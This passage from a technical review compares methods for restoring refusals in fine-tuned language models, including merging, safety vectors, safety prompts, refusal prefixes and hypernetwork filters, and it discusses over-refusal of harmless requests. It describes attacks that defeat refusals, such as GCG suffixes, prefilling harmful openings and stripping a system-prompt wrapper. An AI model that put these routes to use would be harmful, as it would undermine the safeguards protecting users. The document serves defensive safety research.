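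All the merging methods gave similar results except TIES, which trims small changes and resolves sign conflicts between the models. With TIES, Qwen-2.5's accuracy on GSM8K was 56.7%, close to the aligned model's 54.6%, so the merge had erased nearly all of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

The harmful prompts in these tests don't measure whether a repaired model also refuses harmless requests. Chhabra and colleagues, who were testing their own rival method, applied SafeMERGE to five medical, legal and financial models and gave them 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. The share of mistaken refusals rose by 11 to 19 percentage points, averaging 15. The reference model is a plausible cause, since its extra training used only harmful requests.

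### When the aligned model can serve as the reference

Whether SafeMERGE is data-free depends on its reference model. If the aligned model itself could serve as the reference, the method would not require collecting safety data. ΔW_safe would then be zero, and SafeMERGE would only multiply the suspect updates by λ.

Djuhera and colleagues are not entirely clear about this. They say that released instruct models are safe enough for the similarity test, where the released model and its base supply V. A few lines later they say that an off-the-shelf instruct model "is not sufficient", without saying for what. Their other remarks suggest that they mean merging. They point out that some instruct models, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, are not safety-aligned, and that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is noticeably less safe than Llama-2-7B-Chat.

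In the SafeMERGE results, the reference model's extra safety training seems to matter more for some models than for others. It lowered Qwen-2's DirectHarm rate from 18.2% to 6.8% with 500 examples, and Llama-2's from 5.0% to 1.3% with 1,000. More examples did not always help, as Qwen-2's rate was back up to 9.2% with 2,500. SafeMERGE made Llama-3.1 and both Qwen models safer than the aligned model, which shrinking the fine-tuning update alone would not be expected to do. With λ at 0.8, a suspect layer keeps four fifths of that update, so much of the improvement probably comes from the safety update that SafeMERGE adds.

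A user can therefore choose a reference by measuring the aligned model's own attack success rate. If that rate is acceptable, the aligned model can serve as the reference, and computing the repair requires no safety data. If it isn't, the user needs a reference trained on safety data. SafeMERGE as published uses such a reference, so it is not data-free.

### When merging costs too much

Djuhera and colleagues concluded that merging the whole model with the aligned one erases too much of the new skill, whereas Farn and colleagues found almost no loss. The disagreement may come partly from λ, which Farn's group chose separately for each task, while Djuhera's group settled on 0.5. The methods may also have differed. Djuhera's group gives the formula as θ_fine-tuned + 0.5θ_aligned, which would make most of the model's weights about one and a half times too large. A model with such weights would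 hardly have scored as well as theirs did, so they presumably used a different formula, most likely an average.

How well merging works also depends on the task. Learning an answer format may take only a small part of an update, but learning new facts or a hard skill may take nearly all of it, and then halving the update loses roughly half the gain. That is about what happened to three of the four models on one of Djuhera's sets of telecom questions. No λ works well for such a task, because a value high enough to keep the skill also keeps most of the damage to refusals.

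Merging scales the whole update by a single number, λ, so it can't separate useful changes from harmful ones. Suppose the update is the sum of a part T that the task needs and a part H that weakens refusals. Merging gives λT + λH, so the ratio of T to H is the same at every λ. Merging succeeds only if the model can lose some of T and still do the task, while refusals recover as H shrinks. *CSULoRA* and SafeMERGE shrink some parts of the update more than others to change that ratio, and both rely on V to find the harmful parts. If V doesn't identify those parts well, both methods may do no better than plain scaling.

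## Adding a safety vector

Safety-vector methods leave the fine-tuning update at full size and add a second set of weight changes meant to cancel only its harmful part, whereas merging shrinks the whole update.

### Task arithmetic

The idea comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned a model on one task and subtracted its original weights from the new ones. They call the difference a task vector, τ. Adding it to a model of the same architecture should add the behaviour, and subtracting it should remove the behaviour:

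θ_new = θ + λτ,

where a negative λ means subtraction. They chose λ by testing on held-out data.

In one experiment, researchers made the language model GPT-2 Large less toxic by fine-tuning a copy on toxic internet comments and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs was 4.8% for the original model, 57% for the fine-tuned copy, and 0.8% after the subtraction. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9 on Wikipedia text. A random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the effect depended on the task vector's direction.

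Ilharco and colleagues also found that vectors for different image tasks were nearly perpendicular, which may be why adding one did little harm to another. But *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that because networks are highly nonlinear, the combined effect of two weight changes can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

The source of the safety vector determines whether the repair needs data or training. Subtracting a deliberately harmful model from the aligned one requires harmful examples and a training run to make the harmful model. Subtracting the base model from the aligned one gives V and requires only those two checkpoints. A vector can also be computed from a model's activations, which requires prompts but no training.

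### RESTA: subtracting a harmful update

RESTA (Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic) applies the GPT-2 recipe to refusals. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, treat the fine-tuning update as the sum of a useful task shift T and a loss of safety:

ΔW = T − cS,

where S is the safety vector and c is the unknown amount of safety lost. Adding γS to the fine-tuned model gives

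ΔW + γS = T − (c − γ)S.

If γ equals c, adding γS cancels the safety loss and leaves only the task shift. If c is 0.6, setting γ to 0.5 restores most of the lost safety, while setting it to 1 overshoots by 0.4S. The method assumes that fine-tuning always reduces safety along the same direction S, whatever the task.

Bhardwaj and colleagues decided against using V as S because alignment training teaches helpfulness and harmlessness together. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtracted the resulting model's weights from those of the original chat model. Both models are helpful, so the difference should mostly concern safety. RESTA therefore requires both data and training, although one vector can be used for many models fine-tuned from the same aligned model.

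Before adding the safety vector, one can optionally apply DARE to the fine-tuning update. With the paper's setting, DARE drops 30% of the update's entries and divides the rest by 0.7, which enlarges them by 43%.

The tests covered models fine-tuned on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code, and on maths, all with γ set to 0.5. The table gives the average share of answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe. CatQA is the paper's own set of 550 harmful questions.

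| Fine-tuning | Test | Aligned | Fine-tuned | RESTA | RESTA with DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | CatQA | 2.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% | 12.2% |
| LoRA | Three other sets | 1.5% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| Full | CatQA | 2.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Full | Three other sets | 1.5% | 9.2% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

RESTA removed most of the damage, and DARE improved the results only a little further. The results on the three other sets are better evidence than those on CatQA, because the 100 questions used to build the vector came from CatQA. The vector worked less well in other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of CatQA, it lowered the share of unsafe responses after LoRA training from 53.6% to 27.4%, still above the aligned model's 10.2%.

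The paper reports a loss in task performance of 2.41% for LoRA and 0.47% for full fine-tuning. These percentages match relative changes in the reported scores; the average LoRA score fell by less than one percentage point. The model trained on Chinese instructions stayed close to its original performance up to γ = 1, by which point it was as safe as the aligned model.

Other groups found much larger losses in performance. In *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied RESTA to a fully fine-tuned model with 1.1 billion parameters. Its score on GSM8K fell from 15.1% to 2.9%, close to the 1.3% it scored before learning the task. In the *CSULoRA* experiments, RESTA at γ = 0.5 brought the attack success rate close to the aligned model's but left both models worse at following instructions than before fine-tuning.

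One possible reason is that the harmful copy's training also rewarded it for answering questions directly and in a certain style. Subtracting the resulting update may weaken these habits too, and a fine-tuned model may need them for its task.

### Keeping only part of the vector

Yi and colleagues proposed subspace-oriented model fusion, an early method that is more selective. It learns a mask that marks which entries of the fine-tuning update to keep, and returns the other weights to their aligned values. On the 1.1-billion-parameter model, this kept the GSM8K score at 15.2% or higher. But the method needs both safety data and training, because the mask has one trainable number per entry of the update and learns these numbers from pairs of safe and unsafe answers.

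LSSF (Low-Rank Safety Subspace Fusion) filters the safety vector without training a mask. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, start with a vector like RESTA's, made by fine-tuning the aligned model on 500 harmful examples. They assume that its safety content lies in a limited number of output directions and that much of the rest suppresses general ability. For each weight matrix W, the steps are:

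1. Run 128 harmful prompts, each with a refusal, through the aligned model and record the outputs of W.
2. Standardise the outputs and use a singular value decomposition to find their main directions, with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on.
3. Keep the r strongest directions and project the safety vector onto them.
4. Add the projected vector to the fine-tuned weights, optionally giving extra weight to the strongest directions.

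The rank r differs from matrix to matrix. The program computes each direction's share of the total energy, pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ², and its contribution to the entropy, −pᵢ log pᵢ. It keeps just enough directions for their contributions to exceed a fraction η of the total entropy. Zhou and colleagues used η = 0.9 in their tests of different model sizes.

Suppose four directions have energy shares of 0.70, 0.22, 0.06 and 0.02. Their entropy contributions are 0.250, 0.333, 0.169 and 0.078, which add up to 0.830. The first two account for 70% of the entropy and the first three for 91%, so the program keeps three. A rule based on 90% of the energy would keep only two. The entropy rule keeps more weak directions, so the "low-rank" part it keeps may still be a large share of the matrix.

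The paper compares LSSF with RESTA on two models. It scores the two classification tasks by accuracy and the medical questions by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference answer.

| Model | Task | Task score: fine-tuned → RESTA → LSSF | Refusals on CatQA: fine-tuned → RESTA → LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News topics | 0.86 → 0.69 → 0.85 | 12% → 72% → 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yahoo questions | 0.63 → 0.25 → 0.64 | 12% → 62% → 99% |
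| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical answers | 0.44 → 0.18 → 0.42 | 12% → 97% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News topics | 0.91 → 0.92 → 0.92 | 19% → 92% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yahoo questions | 0.68 → 0.63 → 0.68 | 12% → 81% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Medical answers | 0.44 → 0.34 → 0.42 | 15% → 95% → 95% |

LSSF restored nearly all refusals with little loss in task performance. The comparison puts RESTA at a disadvantage, though, because Zhou and colleagues ran it at γ = 1, twice the strength Bhardwaj's group recommended. The fine-tuning data seems to have included harmful examples from the same dataset used to build the safety vector. If so, the vector was unusually well matched to the damage, and a model fine-tuned on harmless data would be a harder test.

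A separate experiment gives better evidence for the filtering step. The group trained Llama-3.1 on a dataset of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals. The trained model refused more of them, but its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 68.3% to 20.0%. When the group added only the filtered part of that weight change to the original model, it matched the trained model's refusal rates and scored 68.5% on BBH.

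It is less clear why the filter works. The recorded outputs come only from harmful prompts and refusals, with no harmless text for comparison, so their main directions probably include much ordinary language processing. The paper offers a proof that the safety content and the main directions share a subspace. But the proof assumes most of what needs to be proved, which is that the part of the vector that suppresses general ability lies outside those directions.

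### LoX: extending V before fine-tuning

LoX (Low-Rank Extrapolation) needs no harmful copy. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, take the vector from V and add it to the aligned model before anyone fine-tunes it. For each matrix, the new weights are

W_LoX = W_base + V + α U_k U_kᵀ V,

where the columns of U_k are the k strongest output directions of V. The formula multiplies the part of V in those directions by 1 + α and leaves the rest of V unchanged. With α at 1.25, alignment training's largest changes become 2.25 times as big.

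To choose k, Perin and colleagues kept the r strongest directions of V in every matrix, added them to the base model and measured the attack success rate. They set k to the smallest r that brought the rate within one percentage point of the aligned model's. Out of thousands of directions per matrix, k was 6 for their main Llama-2 model and 3 for the others. Once k and α are fixed, LoX needs only the two checkpoints, but choosing k this way requires harmful prompts.

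The group aligned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B itself by training them on human preference data. The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning, without and with LoX. The last column shows the average over three runs of fine-tuning on ten examples that train a model to be absolutely obedient.

| Model | Preference examples | GSM8K | Alpaca | Obedience examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22,500 | 47% → 13% | 69% → 56% | 69% → 81% |
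| Llama-2-7B | 65,600 | 11% → 0% | 32% → 9% | 84% → 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 22,500 | 12% → 10% | 80% → 77% | 48% → 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 65,600 | 22% → 10% | 69% → 66% | 37% → 3% |

For the Llama-2 model with more alignment data, LoX also reduced the rate from 52% to 7% after training on Dolly and from 63% to 9% after training on 100 harmful examples. GSM8K accuracy was nearly the same with LoX (36.5%) as without it (37.1%).

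The gains are uneven. LoX barely helped Mistral after Alpaca, and it made the less-aligned Llama-2 model worse after the obedience examples. In the better-aligned Llama-2 model, the three obedience runs with LoX gave rates of 12%, 38% and 77%, so the average of 42% is a poor guide to any single run. LoX also gave no protection on GSM8K at the highest learning rate tested.

According to the paper, LoX works because it moves an aligned model from near the edge of a safe region to further inside, so the same fine-tuning no longer pushes it out. Maps of the attack success rate around the Llama-2 model fit this explanation.

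A second argument is weaker. The group found that after fine-tuning, a smaller share of V + ΔW, the total change since the base model, lay in V's leading directions. But any update mostly outside those directions would lower that share, whether or not it harmed safety.

These results may not carry over to commercial chat models. In the LoX experiments, V came from a single round of preference training. A commercial developer's V reflects much more training, so its strongest directions may have little to do with refusals.

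LoX suits someone who has not yet fine-tuned their model or who can fine-tune it again. Unlike Vaccine and RepNoise, it does not require repeating the safety training, so anyone who can download both checkpoints can apply it. Perin and colleagues did not test adding the same vector to an already fine-tuned model.

### SPECTRA: transferring the refusal direction

SPECTRA takes its vector from activations. Chhabra and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts through the aligned model. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one to get a candidate direction. They then used 32 more prompts of each kind to pick the candidate, r, that best controlled refusals. Removing r from the activations should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

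The next step writes r into one layer of the fine-tuned model. Another set of harmful prompts shows which output directions of a weight matrix W are most active on harmful text, and Π is the projector onto them. The new matrix is

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W.

If the old matrix gave the output h, the new one gives

h′ = h + α (rᵀΠh) r.

The push toward refusal therefore depends on the input. It is strong when the output has a large component along r inside the harmful subspace, and very weak when that component is close to zero.

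The formula amplifies the existing signal and keeps its sign, so if a harmful request produces a negative rᵀΠh, SPECTRA pushes the output away from refusal. This did not seem to be usual in the medical Llama-2 model that the group studied. Its edited layer still wrote a refusal signal on harmful prompts, though the signal was about a quarter weaker than in the aligned model. Almost all of the weakening came from earlier layers, so SPECTRA boosts the weakened signal instead of undoing the change that weakened it.

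An earlier method, ROSI, also writes a refusal direction into the weights. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes this edit as a small, consistent push toward refusal that isn't restricted to a harmful subspace.

Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA on five publicly available fine-tuned models. The first results column gives the attack success rate on harmful requests from the model's own field. The second gives the rate under GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to each request. The last gives the change in the refusal rate on 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions, in percentage points.

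| Model | Field | Attack success, own field | Attack success, GCG | Change in mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Medicine | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% | +0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | Law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | −0.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Medicine | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% | +1.3 |

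The improvement was largest for Gemma. For the Llama-2 finance model, the fall on financial requests was two answers out of 142, and nearly half of the GCG attacks still succeeded. Scores in each model's own field fell by at most about two points. The biggest loss on general tests was five points, for the Gemma finance model on yes/no reading questions.

Mistaken refusals rose by an average of 0.2 points with SPECTRA and by 7.5 points with ROSI. The harmful subspace is a likely reason for the difference, but it is not very narrow. For Llama-2, Π keeps 2,096 of 4,096 dimensions in the medical and finance models and 3,096 in the law model.

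The medical Llama-2 model also did well without Π. Writing r into the full matrices at a lower strength cut GCG attack success from 31% to 4%. If Π matters, it is probably because it protects harmless requests. The comparison with ROSI can't show whether it does, because the two formulas also differ in other ways.

Chhabra and colleagues tuned α and the rank separately for each model. Some of the prompts used to find r came from AdvBench, which also supplied prompts for the general safety tests. The results on requests from each model's own field are more convincing because those requests came from other sources.

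### When the vector is too large

Unlike merging with a weight between 0 and 1, adding a vector can take the weights past the aligned model, and increasing γ or α will eventually damage the model. Part of the damage comes from whatever the vector contains besides safety, since a larger multiple adds more of that too. A large step may also take the weights beyond the region where the effects of weight changes add up.

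In LoX, an α of 1.25 lowered the better-aligned Llama-2 model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, before any fine-tuning, and reduced some refusals to the single word "No". At 1.5, the model answered harmful requests with nonsense. Extending all of V instead of its six strongest directions produced nonsense already at 1.25. For one of the Mistral models, α could go no higher than 0.5.

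A vector that is too small can also fail. With α at 0.5, the same Llama-2 model had an attack success rate of 98% after training on the obedience examples, compared with 84% without LoX. The best strength may therefore lie in a fairly narrow range, which differs between models.

Adding a safety vector can damage a model without making it safer. RESTA at full strength cut Llama-3.1's accuracy on the Yahoo questions from 0.63 to 0.25, yet the model refused only 33% of AdvBench requests. In other cases the model refuses too much. When Chhabra and colleagues added a refusal direction to the activations while the model was running, mistaken refusals rose by an average of 94 percentage points.

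A user choosing the strength should therefore measure attack success, task performance and refusals of harmless requests at each setting. It makes sense to start well below the published value and stop at the smallest vector that restores enough refusals of harmful requests. Reading some of the answers also helps, because a judge that checks only for harmful content may score nonsense as safe.

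## Restoring refusals at inference time with the weights unchanged

A deployer who can't edit a fine-tuned model's weights can still influence its answers through the system prompt. Deployers with more access can also set the opening words of an answer or change how the model picks each token.

In *SafeTune*, a software library of safety repairs, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out that methods which act during generation put a wrapper around the model and leave its weights unchanged. Anyone who runs the weights without the wrapper gets the unrepaired model.

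### Fine-tune without a safety prompt, then add one

A prompt template is the fixed text that a deployer puts around every request. It may include a safety prompt, such as the one Meta recommended for Llama 2, which tells the model to be helpful, honest and safe. Developers usually keep the same template for training and deployment, because a mismatch can hurt task performance. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead recommends fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at deployment.

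They reason that fine-tuning on harmless examples may teach a model to comply with requests in general, and that this tendency should be strongest when a new request has the same format as the training examples. Changing the format should weaken the tendency, and the safety prompt also includes a direct instruction to refuse.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K three times with each template. They measured attack success on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 harmful requests they created for the study, and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the answer the worst harmfulness score.

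| Training template | Test template | GSM8K accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Plain | Plain | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Safety prompt | Plain | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| Plain | Safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |

The recommended combination, in the last row, nearly restored the aligned model's refusals and lowered accuracy by about three points. Using the safety prompt in both training and testing was worse than leaving it out of both, probably because training on thousands of ordinary answers that followed the prompt taught the model to ignore it.

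Using different templates for training and testing isn't enough on its own to restore refusals. When the group trained with the plain template and tested with one that added the standard Alpaca wording, attack success rose to 20.5%. The training template also affects task accuracy. A model trained with the Alpaca wording scored 33.1% on GSM8K with that wording but only 21.8% with the safety prompt, so the plain template is the better choice for training.

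The method also worked on OpenOrca, a broader dataset of general instructions. Adding the safety prompt to Llama after fine-tuning reduced attack success from 36.3% to 2.5% without lowering accuracy on science questions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on GSM8K, the rate fell from 22.8% to 4.5%. But even before fine-tuning, the model had answered 27.3% of the harmful requests without a safety prompt, so this result mostly shows that the prompt itself works.

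The safety prompt was less effective against the optimised GCG attack. It lowered the attack success rate of the Llama model fine-tuned on GSM8K from 36.7% to 15.0%, compared with 2% for the aligned model with the same prompt. It was more effective on maths problems that ended in a harmful request, where the rate fell from 22% to 5%.

The training template must be chosen before fine-tuning. Someone who has already trained with a safety prompt can try a different one at inference, but the results vary. For the Llama model trained with Meta's prompt, a prompt that repeats the safety reminder after the user's request reduced attack success from 18.1% to 6.9%. Putting one harmful request and its refusal before each user's request reduced it to 1.6%, though this uses one safety example.

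Lyu and colleagues say they do not yet understand why the method works. Later evidence is mostly indirect. The safety prompts that Li and colleagues tried on reasoning models also restored refusals, but they lowered maths scores more. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found in *ALIGNBEAM* that a safety prompt lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 16.9% to 14.3%. They conclude that system prompts do not reliably fix fine-tuned models. However, they tested the prompt on the base model, which had no safety training for a prompt to bring out, so the result is weak evidence about a fine-tuned aligned model.

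### Starting every answer with an apology

A deployer who controls decoding can write the first words of each answer and let the model continue from there. In September 2026, Guo and colleagues tested this with the prefix "I'm sorry" on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Align-256 had extra safety training on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, and Align-10k had the same training on about 10,000. Both then had an attack success rate of 0% on HEx-PHI. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the rate to 85.70% for Align-256 and 59.60% for Align-10k, and adding the prefix lowered it to 34.85% and 2.12%.

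A refusal prefix may work because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, a pattern that a model can learn in pre-training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), prefixes worked on base models that had never had safety training. Llama-2-7B's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of HEx-PHI requests without a prefix, 14.4% after "I apologize" and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". This is an alternative to the explanation from Guo and colleagues, who argue that a fixed prefix adds no knowledge about safety, so the model must have kept what it needs to refuse.

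This explanation can't account for the gap between Align-256 and Align-10k, because both came from the same pre-trained model. The gap suggests that the larger amount of safety training had an effect that survived fine-tuning and that the prefix could bring out, even though the two versions had looked equally safe before fine-tuning. That effect may be an ability to recognise harm and refuse, or just a strong tendency to complete an apology as a refusal, since Align-10k was trained on thousands of refusals written by GPT-4o.

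Given a harmless request, a model that still recognises harm could apologise and then help, while one with only the habit of refusing would refuse. Guo and colleagues did not test the prefix on harmless requests.

Chawla and colleagues ran such a test, though again on the base Llama-3.1-8B, using the prefix "I cannot comply with that request because...". It raised refusals of AdvBench requests from 17.5% to 97.7%. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 10% to 29% on one set and from 11.0% to 23.7% on another set of requests that only sound dangerous.

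The actual loss of usefulness is probably greater than the measured loss. The scoring program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". The prefix contains that phrase, so the program must have scored only the text after it. Users would see every answer begin with a refusal unless the deployer removed the prefix, and the rest of the answer might not make sense without it. A deployer using a fixed prefix therefore needs some way to decide which requests should get it.

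A refusal at the start also doesn't guarantee one at the end. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct sometimes wrote a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway.

### Borrowing the opening from an aligned model

ALIGNBEAM lets a second, aligned model influence the opening instead of fixing its words. At each of the first few tokens, it mixes the two models' predictions:

p(token) = α p_aligned(token) + (1 − α) p_fine-tuned(token),

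then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "I" 0.1, while the aligned model gives them 0.05 and 0.8. With α at 0.5, "Sure" gets 0.325 and "I" gets 0.45, so the answer is now more likely to begin as a refusal. The program matches tokens by their text, so the two models can come from different families. By default it builds three openings of six tokens each, lets the fine-tuned model complete them, and returns the answer that a small judge model rates safest.

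The method needs no training or safety data, but the deployer must run another model. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the aligned model, refusals of AdvBench requests rose from 29.6% to 94.8% for a finance model and from 40.2% to 91.7% for a medical model. On WildJailbreak, a set of longer and more disguised requests, the medical model's refusal rate rose only from 14.1% to 16.2%. Answers took about five to seven times as long to generate.

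One test resembles the usual repair problem because it used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on wealth-management data. ALIGNBEAM raised the share of safe answers on one set of harmful prompts from 75.7% to 85.0%, but lowered it on WildJailbreak from 81.4% to 62.9%. The repaired model also included a refusal phrase in its answers to 53% of a set of harmless requests. For a lightly damaged model, ALIGNBEAM could easily do more harm than good.

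### HyperSafe: routing harmful requests to a refusal

HyperSafe decides which requests to refuse before the model starts to answer. The method, described in *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026), attaches a small side network to the fine-tuned model. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the side network's weights. For a new fine-tuned model, the steps are:

1. Run 50 prompts from the model's task through it and average the activations at each layer. These averages are the model's "fingerprint".
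2. Feed the fingerprint to the hypernetwork, which outputs the side network's weights in a single pass. The side network has 12 layers and is 3–4% of the size of the main model.
3. For each user request, let the side network read the fine-tuned model's activations and produce a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful).
4. Return a refusal if the score is above 0.5. Otherwise, let the fine-tuned model answer as usual.

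Each layer of the side network combines activations from a matching layer of the main model with the output of the side layer before it. The hypernetwork also sets the balance between the two.

Aliev and colleagues tested HyperSafe on versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B fine-tuned on 12 datasets that the hypernetwork had not seen. Average harmful response rates on three benchmarks fell from 19–31% to 0.1% or less, and no single model exceeded 1%. Average task accuracy dropped from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen. The Llama models trained on news classification and on Dolly lost the most accuracy, about 3.5 points each.

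As the paper says, HyperSafe needs no safety data or gradient updates at deployment, but building its hypernetwork requires both. For each model family, the developers fine-tuned the aligned model on 18 datasets and trained a side network for every resulting model, using about 7,000 harmful examples from the BeaverTails dataset. They then trained the hypernetwork to reproduce those side networks. A user therefore benefits only if someone has already done this work for the same aligned model.

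HyperSafe works more like a new filter than a way of recovering the old refusals, because its harmful response rates are lower than those of the aligned models, which were as high as 4.7%. The filter may not depend much on the individual checkpoint. Leaving out the task-specific prompts for the fingerprint raised the harmful rate only from 0.1% to 0.3% and lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points. A side network generated for a LoRA model also worked unchanged on a fully fine-tuned model for the same task.

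The choice of training datasets mattered more. Training the hypernetwork without general instruction datasets raised the harmful rate to 4.9%, slightly above the aligned Llama's 4.0%.

The effect on harmless requests is less certain than the accuracy figures suggest. In training, the harmless prompts came from each model's own task and the harmful ones from BeaverTails. A side network could separate them by flagging anything unlike the task, and it would still do well in tests built the same way. Accuracy barely changed on Alpaca, whose instructions cover many subjects, and this is some evidence against that possibility. The paper has no dedicated test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a deployer should run one.

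### Control of the prompt and surviving refusals

All these methods assume that the deployer keeps control of the wrapper. Lyu and colleagues explicitly assume that the model's owner enforces the template and that an attacker can only send requests through it. A user who can replace the system prompt can remove the protection.

Control over an answer's opening words matters even more because setting them can also produce harmful answers. When Qi, Panda and colleagues began aligned models' answers with the first few tokens of a harmful reply, the rates of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

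*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reverses Lyu's approach. The researchers trained VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, with a safety prompt and tested it without one, because people who download open models can't be relied on to add the prompt. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. This is consistent with Lyu's finding that training with a safety prompt makes models less safe, because Latif's training also rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests, so the prompt came before refusals as well as ordinary answers. The method therefore uses both safety data and further training.

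The methods also need different kinds of access. A safety prompt requires only the system prompt, and a prefix requires an interface that accepts a partly written answer. ALIGNBEAM needs the probabilities of the next token, while HyperSafe needs the model's internal activations. Someone with that much access usually holds the weights and could edit them instead, but a wrapper leaves the fine-tuned model intact and is easy to remove.

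A safety prompt works only if the fine-tuned model can still refuse. ALIGNBEAM depends less on that ability because it brings in refusals from another model. HyperSafe supplies the refusal itself and requires only that harmful requests remain distinguishable from harmless ones in the activations, as they were in all 138 fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues examined. After heavy fine-tuning, a safety prompt may therefore fail where HyperSafe still works. Even then, retraining may take few examples. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with 50 safety examples after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples.

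## Does the alignment difference isolate safety?

Safe LoRA, AsFT, SPLoRA, CSULoRA and SafeMERGE all use the alignment difference, V, to tell harmful weight changes from useful ones, whereas a safety prompt or wrapper doesn't depend on V. The five methods assume that V marks directions specific to safety, which is doubtful because V also contains everything else the developer taught the model after pre-training.

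Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption most thoroughly in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. In Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and three Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, they found no set of directions that affected safety alone. Other groups have reported evidence for separable safety directions, though they mostly measured something else. A simpler explanation for why projection restores refusals is that it makes the update smaller.

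### Energy kept and the random controls

For each weight matrix, Ponkshe and colleagues take the k strongest output directions of V as the columns of a matrix U_k and build the projector P_k = U_kU_kᵀ. This is a true projector, unlike Safe LoRA's C. It splits an update into a part inside V's leading directions, P_kΔW, and a part outside them, (I − P_k)ΔW. The energy kept is the inside part's share of the squared norm:

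E_k = ‖P_kΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖².

If an update has norm 5 and the part of it inside V has norm 3, the fraction of energy kept is 9/25, or 0.36. An update unrelated to V should keep about k/d of its energy, where d is the number of output dimensions.

They repeated every projection with two random controls. One uses k of V's directions picked at random instead of the strongest k, and the other uses the leading directions of a random matrix of the same shape. Both controls kept about as much energy as the projection onto V's leading directions, so any difference in the model's behaviour must come from which directions were kept.

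### Keeping only V's leading directions

The group fully fine-tuned one copy of each aligned model on 20,000 maths problems and another on 4,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails. The energy kept rose linearly with the number of directions for both the maths and harmful updates, and the random controls gave the same line. So V's leading directions held no more of a harmful update than of a useful one.

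The effect on behaviour was less even. The table shows the results when the group kept only a quarter of the directions, either random ones (using the random matrix) or the leading quarter of V. Maths accuracy is measured on GSM8K after training on maths. Harmfulness is the average score, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4o-mini gave to responses on AdvBench after training on harmful answers.

| Model | Maths accuracy: aligned → random quarter → leading quarter → whole update | Harmfulness: aligned → random quarter → leading quarter → whole update |
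|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% → 17% → 21% → 36% | 2.80 → 3.05 → 3.29 → 4.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% → 23% → 24% → 30% | 1.74 → 1.91 → 2.34 → 3.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47% → 50% → 53% → 61% | 1.55 → 1.65 → 1.80 → 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61% → 63% → 64% → 72% | 1.47 → 1.50 → 1.71 → 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74% → 75% → 74% → 81% | 1.30 → 1.40 → 1.56 → 2.12 |

The leading quarter of V's directions produced between 32% and 46% of the full rise in harmfulness, while a random quarter produced between 4% and 20%. The leading quarter also improved maths more than the random quarter did in every model except the largest Qwen. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that weight changes along V's leading directions have a large effect on behaviour, whether good or bad.

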